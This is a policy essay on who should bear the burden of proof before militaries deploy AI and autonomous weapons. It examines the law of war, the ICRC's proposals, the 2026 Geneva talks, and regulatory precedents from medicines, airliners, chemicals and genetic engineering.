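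Remote control provides some of the same benefits as autonomy. A drone pilot in a bunker doesn't have to shoot first to survive, so an army can get much of the advantage of an expendable machine while a person still decides when to fire. Arkin acknowledges that drone operators have committed abuses too, so keeping operators out of danger doesn't prevent all abuse. Autonomy adds the most when jamming cuts the link between operator and machine, but then nobody can correct the machine if it is wrong.

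Arkin thinks robots can outperform soldiers "but not soon and not easily". In a later article in *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) limits them to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone. He would use them alongside soldiers in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. He opposes a pre-emptive ban but supports a moratorium until researchers establish whether the humanitarian benefit is achievable. In the earlier paper, he reads existing law as barring these weapons until they have been shown to distinguish civilians from combatants. Arkin, the best-known advocate of humane military robots, therefore puts the burden of proof on the people who want to field them, so his argument gives little support to a policy of treating tests as blockers.

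Better evidence that autonomous targeting is accurate would not answer every objection to it. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. He still thinks it is unethical, because it fails to show the respect for people that underlies the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

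### Would the faster side win?

Russia is certainly not holding back military AI. Three days before the petrol station attack, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia was using AI-guided Molniya drones in large numbers, and that conventional drone detectors might give no early warning of them. Maksym Savanevskyi works for The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that develops AI for drones. He argues in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) that nobody can stop the development of autonomous drones any more. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is probably right about small drones.

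The side that moves fastest won't necessarily win. To be decisive, its advantage has to be big enough to settle the war before the other side catches up. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, although encrypted software takes much longer. Both armies in Ukraine now have AI guidance, and it hasn't ended the war. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst attributes Ukraine's improved performance partly to better use of drones but much more to combining them with infantry and artillery.

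Earlier predictions of this kind have also disappointed. After the 1991 Gulf War, American auditors examined the claim that laser-guided weapons needed one bomb per target. Abou-Elias and Hartung quote their finding that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. The decisive advantage remains a conjecture, and Hegseth offered no evidence for it. A few past cases can't rule out a larger jump, though, particularly as AI is improving much faster than bombs did. Hegseth also wrote that the United States already leads in military AI, and such a lead would give it some time to test.

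Deploying a system hastily can also weaken the army that uses it, as when Patriot batteries shot down coalition aircraft. Abou-Elias and Hartung recount how the Viet Cong defeated expensive American sensors with simple countermeasures. Soldiers who see a system make mistakes may switch it off, and the army then loses the system's benefits. These risks give commanders a selfish reason to test for some faults, but not all. They may consider a drone reliable enough if it destroys every tank, even if it also destroys some of the farm trucks nearby.

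A simple model shows how these accidents affect a race. The invented numbers below are one state's expected losses, before counting accidents with its own rushed systems. Its rival faces the same choice.

| Own choice | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 10 | 50 |
| Rush | 5 | 30 |

Here each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each loses 30. If both had tested, each would have lost only 10. Suppose accidents add a further loss *a* for a state that rushes. If *a* is above 5, a state that expects its rival to test should test too. If *a* is above 20, it should test even when the rival rushes. Between 5 and 20, a state's best choice depends on whether it expects its rival to test, so two states that would both prefer to test may rush because they mistrust each other.

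That mistrust is hard to dispel when the weapons use AI. Regan and Davidovic, in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, point out that one state can't see another's software the way it can count tanks, and that any estimate soon goes out of date. They accept that a state may develop such weapons to protect its people, but their theory of just preparation for war also requires it to test rigorously before deployment and to avoid frightening other states into skipping their own tests. Their advice to governments includes not talking about an "AI arms race" or claiming an overwhelming advantage. Hegseth did both, calling for "dominance" and telling his audience that America's potential adversaries were running a wartime arms race.

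They also suggest that states publish how they test, but not the results for particular weapons, and share methods for shutting a system down safely. They concede that this could help an enemy build more reliable weapons. Reassurance also does little for a country that is already under attack. Russia would almost certainly still have used its Molniyas if Ukraine had published its test procedures. The United States and China are not at war, so each has more to gain from knowing that the other tests. The duty to test does not depend on the rival's conduct, because a family killed by an untested weapon has the same complaint whether or not the other army tested its own.

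### When speed saves more lives

Suppose a system would save *L* lives a month, further testing would take *m* months, a failure would kill *F* people, and the testing would lower the chance of a failure by *d*. Waiting for the tests would then mean *Lm* more deaths during the delay, but would prevent an average of *dF* deaths from failure. Deploying without the further testing saves more lives when *Lm* is greater than *dF*.

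If a new air-defence system would save 20 people a month in a city under nightly attack, delaying it six months for testing would lead to 120 deaths. If the tests cut the chance of shooting down an airliner with 200 people on board from 10 per cent to 2, they would save 16 lives on average, so the city should have the system now. In a country at peace, with a 5 per cent chance of war in those six months, the same delay would lead to at most six deaths on average, so the ministry should test first. It could build the system and train crews in the meantime, which would further reduce the deaths expected from waiting.

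Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In the example, that means treating a 5 per cent chance of war as a certainty, which reverses the answer. He could reply that the United States was at war with Iran seven weeks later, so a low estimate of the chance of war would have misled his officials. But the strike on the school in Minab came on the first day of that war, and haste reportedly contributed to it. No public evidence connects the memorandum to the strike, but *F* has to include errors of this kind.

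The case for deploying a system quickly outweighs the case for more testing only if people whom the system would protect are dying now, the existing alternative is poor, and failures are limited or unlikely to become much rarer with more testing. Interceptors over Ukrainian cities plausibly meet these conditions, because Ukraine has closed its airspace to civil flights and any drone they miss would have got through without them. Guidance software for the last stretch of a flight probably meets them too when a pilot has already chosen a military target and few civilians live nearby. So do ground robots that carry supplies or wounded soldiers.

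A language model that advises on escalation is unlikely to meet these conditions, for the same reasons that the worst-case rule suits it. For software that recommends targets in a city, the result again depends on whose deaths the ministry counts, and a ministry that counts only its own people's deaths will nearly always conclude that acting quickly is better.

An army can field many systems in stages. Regan and Davidovic recommend graded fielding, in which an army certifies a few functions first and keeps testing the rest, much as a hospital gradually lets junior doctors work unsupervised. An army could use a drone's navigation software this month and leave its target selection switched off until the trials are finished. The only lives lost to delay would then be those that target selection would have saved.

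## What does the law of war require when safety is in doubt?

Soldiers must obey the law of war whenever they use a new system, however gradually their army introduces it. This law, also called international humanitarian law, limits whom and what armed forces may attack and how. Several of its rules on doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that the United States signed but never ratified. Most of these rules cover doubt about a particular target, and a ministry that doubts whether a new weapon works has much less guidance.

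### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of the Protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians as low as possible. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, or that harm to civilians would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so a platoon under fire can do less checking than a headquarters that has had a target on file for years.

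These duties apply at a later stage than the precautionary principle, though the two sound alike. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to buy Trumbull's drone, which mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The precautionary principle is meant for decisions like this one. Article 57 does not govern the purchase, because nobody is planning an attack yet. After the purchase, a commander who wants to use the drone must take precautions, such as flying it only at night. Article 57 also applies when nothing is uncertain. A commander who knows that a strike will kill three neighbours must still look for a way to spare them.

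The weapons an army buys affect which precautions its commanders can take later. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, argues that an army can't skip a precaution merely because its autonomous weapon makes that precaution impossible. If a different weapon would have let someone warn civilians or stop the strike, the commander may have to use that one. This only helps if the army has such a weapon. If a defence ministry replaces all its piloted drones with ones that nobody can recall, cancelling a drone strike after launch is already infeasible when a commander starts planning.

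Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC thinks it begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody chooses the targets after that. On this view, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and for as long as it is active. That may be manageable for ten minutes over open sea, but probably not for a day over a city. The commander must also know how the weapon behaves. A lieutenant can't test a drone on 300 school buses before using it, so she depends on the ministry's tests. If those were poor, she must either guess how the drone will behave or not use it.

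### Who is a civilian when nobody is sure?

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, soldiers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Both rules put the burden of proof on the attacker, who should not attack if the evidence is inconclusive.

The presumption works only if the person who decides knows about the doubt. An analyst had reportedly questioned the Minab school's entry years before the strike, but an officer who saw only the approved entry might have had no doubt. The duty to verify targets is more useful in such a case because it applies even to officers who feel sure. No public inquiry has decided whether American commanders breached that duty.

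The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it in 1998, the government declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual stated that no such presumption existed in customary law. A revision that month instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

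Someone has to decide in advance how much doubt is acceptable when an autonomous weapon attacks. Suppose engineers program a drone to attack anyone its software rates as at least 90 per cent likely to be a combatant. If the ratings are accurate, one in ten of the people rated at exactly 90 per cent will be a civilian. By setting that threshold, the engineers have chosen a standard of proof for every strike the drone makes, and the commander may not know what it is.

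The ICRC doubts that any such number could be adequate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell for his own profit keeps his protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor like one about to pick up a weapon and fire. These examples show that a test on photographs of soldiers and civilians would leave out much of what the law requires an attacker to judge. They don't prove that machines would do worse than human soldiers, who misread such scenes too.

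### What a weapons review leaves open

Article 36 comes closer to the precautionary principle because it applies before a weapon enters service. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether the Protocol or any other applicable rule of international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use, and this requires them to be able to understand, predict and explain how it operates.

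Article 36 sets no standard of proof. Suppose two states review the same drone and both want to exclude an error rate of 1 per cent or more. A drone with exactly that rate has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 trials without an error, and about a 5 per cent chance of completing 299. A state that accepts a 50 per cent risk of missing the problem could approve the drone after 69 clean trials, while a state that accepts only 5 per cent would need 299. After 100 clean trials they would reach opposite decisions, and both could say they had complied with Article 36. The article also does not explain why the limit should be 1 per cent.

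The law is also unclear about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. The duty is to "determine" whether the weapon's use would be prohibited, so a ministry that can't tell has arguably not met that duty and should wait. This reading puts the burden of proof on the ministry, and it seems the better one, since a review has little point if the ministry can approve weapons it can't assess. But a government could also conclude that nobody has shown the weapon to be unlawful and then field it.

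Outsiders will rarely find out which reading a government used, because Article 36 creates no duty to publish a review or even to announce that one took place. The reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. They also examine whether the weapon is lawful, which is a narrower question than whether it is safe. A system could pass even if it sometimes shot down its own side's aircraft or might provoke an escalation no one ordered.

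Software causes a further problem because it changes after the review. The ICRC thinks a state must review a weapon again if a modification, including one that results from machine learning, alters how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Engineers know what they have changed when they make an ordinary modification, such as fitting a larger warhead, but retraining can also alter behaviour they meant to leave alone. They may therefore have to do much of a new review to find out whether one is required.

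Many military AI systems may get no review at all. Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes software that recommends targets to a person. If it doesn't, Article 36 requires a state to review a new missile but not the software that helps choose its targets.

### States outside the Protocol

A state that has not joined a treaty may still be bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally binding. It may also be bound by the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, proposed the clause after delegates failed to agree on the status of civilians who resist an occupying army. Versions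 of it appear in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which the United States has ratified.

| Rule | Decision it governs | States outside the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions in attack | How to carry out an attack | Bound by custom |
| Presumption of civilian status | Whether to attack a doubtful target | Disputed; custom at least requires an assessment of the doubt |
| Weapons review | Whether a new weapon is lawful | Disputed; the United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy |
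| Martens clause | Cases that no treaty covers | Bound, but states disagree about its effect |

The United States began reviewing weapons in 1974, before the Protocol existed, but a government can relax a review policy without breaking a treaty. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may waive requirements that are not set by statute.

Some campaigners think the Martens clause already forbids machines to decide whom to kill, because the public finds the idea abhorrent. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. Since the clause did not settle that question, it is unlikely to settle whether a drone's error rate is too high. The clause works more like Principle 15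 of the Rio Declaration. Just as a government can't justify delay merely by pointing to scientific uncertainty, it can't justify a weapon merely by pointing out that no treaty mentions it.

### Environmental law in a weapons review

In *Autonomy and uncertainty* (2016), the legal scholars Nehal Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos suggest a way to fill some of the gaps in Article 36. They describe three kinds of uncertainty about autonomous weapons: what "autonomy" means, when the weapons will arrive, and how they will behave in disorderly, fast-changing places. International environmental law has principles for handling uncertainty, and they argue that reviewers could consider these under Article 36 without a new treaty.

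Bhuta and Pantazopoulos developed this argument partly out of frustration with debates about ideal machines. If people define an autonomous weapon as one that obeys the law of war perfectly, a lawyer can only reply, "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then …" They think lawyers should first ask whether international law sets any standards for designing, testing and authorising the weapon. That question is more useful to a ministry, which has to decide how much to believe the engineers.

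The wording of Article 36 gives the argument some support, because reviewers must consider "any other rule of international law" that applies to their state. But a principle about pollution does not obviously apply to a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank. States also disagree about whether the precautionary principle has become customary law, and Article 36 does not bind states outside the Protocol.

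Environmental law might not shift the burden of proof either. In 2010 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on the river they share. Argentina argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove that a mill would not cause significant damage. The judges accepted that a precautionary approach might help them interpret the treaty on the river, but not that it reversed the burden of proof. They did hold that states must assess an industrial project in advance if it may cause significant harm across a border, and must monitor its effects once it is running.

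Those two duties would improve weapons reviews even if the burden of proof did not change. A duty to assess would stop a ministry from approving a system it had hardly studied, and a duty to monitor would stop it from treating its first review as final when the software changes. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos's proposal is more convincing as a way to get better evidence than as a way to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

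An earlier proposal to bring precaution into the law of war came out of the debate about cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its proponents wanted precaution to be a way of thinking about evidence, uncertainty and the burden of proof that would protect civilians better, rather than a rule that would produce decisions.

Cluster munitions show why they were dissatisfied with the usual approach. Trials suggested that one modern type, the M85, failed to explode about 1 per cent of the time. After Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006, a report by Norwegian People's Aid and Norway's defence research establishment put the rate at about 10 per cent. Duds can kill people who disturb them years later. Yet between 1990 and 2005 the British government made no practical assessment of how its own cluster munitions had affected civilians in combat and kept citing the lower failure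 rates from trials.

When states judged cluster munitions case by case, critics had to show that the harm outweighed the military advantage across many designs and situations. The negotiations that produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions started from a broad ban, and governments that wanted an exemption had to argue for it. One exemption covers munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes munitions that find targets with their own sensors. The negotiators accepted this simple form of autonomy, even with the burden of proof on its proponents, because they thought it would make the weapons less dangerous to civilians.

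A precautionary orientation doesn't dictate a choice, so it avoids the contradictions in strict versions of the precautionary principle. But a reviewer therefore can't use it to decide whether to approve a drone after 100 trials without a failure. It would make her more likely to ask what the trials left out and who would bear the remaining uncertainty.

### Does precaution count the same harm twice?

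A defender of the existing law could object that it already weighs military need against humanity, so adding a precautionary principle would count the same civilian harm twice. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. On this view, the drafters of that rule decided how much civilian harm was acceptable, and adding precaution would change a balance that states had agreed on.

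A good objection to adding a safety margin to individual attacks is that it can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a commander wants to send a drone against an ammunition depot next to a block of flats. If its guidance fails, it will hit the flats and kill 20 people. The testers' best guess is a 1 per cent chance of failure, but it could be as high as 3 per cent. The expected number of deaths from guidance failure is therefore 0.2 at the best guess and 0.6 at the upper limit. A cautious commander uses 0.6, which already allows for the uncertainty about the drone. If another rule then made her triple that figure because the drone is unproven, she would be weighing 1.8 deaths, nine times the best guess. Doubt about whether a target is civilian needs no second rule either, because the presumption of civilian status already settles what to do.

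The objection to precaution is much weaker when a ministry is deciding whether to adopt the drone. The commander in the example had a range of 1 to 3 per cent only because someone had tested the drone. The proportionality rule lets her weigh an estimate of harm, but it doesn't require anyone to produce a good one. If the true rate is 10 per cent, every commander who relies on the tests will underestimate the harm, and none is likely to discover the error by weighing one attack at a time.

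Proportionality covers only harm to civilians and their property, so it also leaves out pilots shot down by their own side and the risk that a false alarm starts a war. Part of the law of war involves no balancing, and a weapon that soldiers can't direct at a military target is unlawful however useful it is. But a reviewer still needs to know how much evidence it takes to show that a particular drone is such a weapon.

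A ministry can avoid counting harm twice by using precaution to decide how much evidence it needs before adopting a system, then giving commanders the resulting estimates with their full range. Commanders should account for the remaining doubt once, when they estimate the harm from an attack.

### The Red Cross position on unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015. It recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable ones (ICRC, 2022). In a later position paper, it was more exact, asking for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC argues that using such a weapon amounts to firing blind, and that existing law already forbids this. A treaty would make the limit explicit for states that read the law differently.

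The most recent statement of the position is the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, from August 2026. The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The ICRC urged states to keep a draft ban on using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It also defended draft requirements that systems be tested in realistic and varied conditions and be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

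The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, whereas a warship will almost certainly still be a military target when the weapon finds it. In another paper from August, the ICRC (2026) says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

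The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is a precautionary rule, though it isn't called one. It would prohibit weapons that people don't understand well enough, because using them could lead to indiscriminate attacks. Doubt would count against a weapon, so anyone who wanted to use it would have to show that people understand it well enough.

Most of the difficulty is in the word "sufficiently". A gunner can't predict where a single shell will land, but she knows roughly how widely a hundred will scatter, and that isn't considered firing blind. The ICRC is sceptical of complex swarms whose behaviour people can describe only with probabilities, but well-founded probabilities are not a problem. A better test is whether the estimate comes from conditions like those of the attack. Explanation is harder still, because engineers can often measure how frequently an image recogniser fails without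 being able to say why. A strict reading would ban nearly all weapons that rely on such software, including ones that attack only warships, while a loose one would let a ministry satisfy the test with a summary of its trials.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The draft that the Red Cross defended came from a group of government experts, who had met for 30 days over three years and adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September. According to a transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the final version included a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted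 the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

The text also covered only weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same experts, defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A treaty with that definition would not cover software that recommends targets to an officer.

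According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that his government saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions and that the weapons could reduce harm. He put the burden of proof on the states that wanted limits and offered no evidence that the weapons were safe.

Those states wanted a binding treaty. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating one in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, suggested letting the talks run until 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution, which Løvold takes as a sign of broad support for controls on AI weapons (2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the November conference,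 the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to Jurist, that count included states that were only open to negotiating.

The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty, gives the sharpest account of the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone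 from the text by half past three.

The adopted mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are understandable, since the experts' task has advanced from formulating elements of an instrument to drafting one, but the mandate does not require them to include any prohibitions.

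The consensus rule also, in effect, puts the burden of proof on states that want a limit. They must persuade every other party, including those building the weapons, and until they succeed, only existing law applies. They could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for cluster munitions, and require its members to prove that a weapon is predictable before using it. But neither Russia nor the United States joined the cluster-munitions convention, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, their weapons would remain under the present rules.

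## How do other dangerous technologies assign the burden of proof?

In Geneva, the states that want limits on autonomous weapons have to persuade all the others. By contrast, a company with a new heart drug can't sell it in the United States until it has persuaded a regulator. Makers of airliners, industrial chemicals, modified crops and even nuclear weapons usually have to produce evidence first too, though how much evidence they need and who judges it vary widely.

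### Medicines after thalidomide

Before 1962, an American company that wanted to sell a new drug had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency failed to act within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012).

This rule nearly let the sedative thalidomide onto the American market. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, found the company's evidence more anecdotal than clinical. She kept asking for better data until news arrived from Europe that women who had taken the drug in pregnancy were having babies with missing or shortened limbs. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. About 20,000 American patients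 still took thalidomide because the company had already given it to doctors in an unregulated trial. The FDA links the drug to 17 affected births in the United States.

Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to show that a drug was safe and also supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled clinical studies that it worked, as the agency's historian explains in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Applications also stopped taking effect automatically, so the FDA had to approve each new drug. That change mattered most for the burden of proof, because an undecided official now kept a drug off the market instead of letting it through.

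The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantial evidence". The agency has traditionally looked for two successful trials. A useless drug has at most one chance in 40 of passing each trial by luck, and about one in 1,600 of passing both. There is no fixed limit for side effects, because patients with cancer will accept harms that patients with a cold will not. Trials miss rare harms, so companies must keep reporting serious side effects after approval.

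Critics say that this system kills people by delaying good drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 afterwards. Other economists replied that innovation had slowed in other countries too, so the law was probably only part of the cause. The pharmacologist William Wardell argued in the 1970s that one heart drug sold in Britain, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew the tablets. Regulators were therefore right to hold it back, but similar drugs did prove to save lives after heart attacks, so Wardell was right that the delay was harmful.

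From 1992 the FDA charged drug companies fees and used the money to hire more reviewers, which reduced the delay without moving the burden of proof. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while harm from drugs that the agency later withdrew had taken away at most 56,000. A defence ministry that finds its testers too slow could likewise hire more of them before it considers waiving tests.

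### Airliners and the one-in-a-billion target

An American aircraft maker has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets the safety rules. For failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the plane, it must show that no single fault can cause them and that they are "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) translates as about a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. The limit is about one in ten million for failures that might kill a few passengers, and one in 100,000 for those that would significantly reduce safety margins without killing anyone.

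The figure of one in a billion didn't come from a crash investigation. British officials worked it out in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million hours of flight.
2. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of those accidents, so system faults in a new aircraft should cause less than one per ten million hours.
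3. Adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophe was impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 kinds and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The number came from rough inputs, but the agency has kept it because aircraft that meet it have been acceptably safe in service.

Demonstrating such a rate by flying the plane would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft, so engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. If two independent control channels each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The FAA doesn't rely on the calculation alone, and it rejects a design that meets the number if experience indicates that the accident can happen. If nobody can validate an important assumption, the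 maker should add margin. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts evidence of how carefully engineers wrote and checked the requirements and the design. It considers assigning a probability to pilots' errors infeasible.

Pilots' errors were the weak point in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitching up too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

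The rule against single faults should have caught the flight-control flaw in Boeing's 737 MAX, but it applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. Boeing rated this failure as less severe because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. In the same way, counting a commander as a safeguard can exempt American targeting software from strict checks.

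The FAA might have challenged the assumption if it had done more of the checking itself. It lets a manufacturer's employees approve many parts of a design on its behalf, so although Boeing formally carried the burden of proof, its own employees helped decide whether it had met the standard. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, a congressional committee found that this practice had left the agency ignorant of some of the plane's features. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) adds that FAA managers had overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing".

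After the crashes, the 737 MAX was grounded and Boeing lost billions of dollars (Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. The agency also took over the final inspection of every new 737 MAX, and later of Boeing's 787s. For months the FAA and Boeing inspected new planes in alternate weeks, and the agency restored Boeing's authority in July 2026 after both had been reaching similar findings (Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA approves new designs separately, and it certified the largest version of the plane, the MAX 10, only in October 2026, after years of delays (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

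Despite the 737 MAX crashes, flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Certification contributed to this improvement, along with better training, engines and air traffic control, but nobody has worked out how much of it is due to certification.

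### Chemicals in Europe and the United States

Since 2007, a European Union law known as REACH has required a company to register any chemical that it makes in the EU, or imports, in quantities of a tonne or more a year. The company must send data on the chemical's hazards to the European Chemicals Agency, with more data required for larger quantities. The relevant article is headed "No data, no market". The standard is mostly procedural, in that the company must supply a specified set of tests and, from ten tonnes a year, an assessment of whether people can use the chemical safely.

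The European Union adopted REACH mainly because governments knew so little about existing chemicals, not in response to a single disaster. An earlier European law had required tests for new chemicals but exempted about 100,000 that were already on the market in 1981. These older substances made up nearly all the chemicals in use, and regulators had to find their hazards themselves.

The United States had the same problem for longer. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on sale without tests. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but it could start production if the agency did not act within 90 days. To order tests, the EPA generally needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to a lot of it, but it often needed the tests to get that evidence. In the act's first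 three decades, the agency required tests for about 200 of the 62,000 chemicals.

Asbestos shows how heavy the regulator's burden was. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban, which it issued in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million. Appeals court judges knew that asbestos was dangerous, but they threw out most of the ban in 1991, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos in commercial use until 2024, after Congress had changed the law. Since 2016 the agency has had to make a finding on each new chemical before production starts. American law has required a similar step for new drugs since 1962.

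The European Commission predicted in 2003 that REACH would cost industry between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion over its first 11 to 15 years, and suggested that the health benefits could reach €50 billion over 30 years. The benefits figure was only an illustration, because nobody knew how many illnesses the untested chemicals were causing. The law has produced data, but some of it is poor. German authorities reported in 2018 that about a third of the registrations they had screened for high-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements. The law originally required the European agency to check only 5 per cent of registrations, and the EU later raised this to 20 per cent. If a defence ministry required a file of evidence for every AI system but hired few people to read the files, it could expect many of them to be inadequate too.

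### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

Biologists once paused some of their own research before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a relative of the bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to pause certain kinds of gene splicing. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

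Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier ones needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and a few had to wait. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this into rules for the research it funded. Scientists had to satisfy a committee that their containment was adequate, but they did not have to prove that the experiment was harmless.

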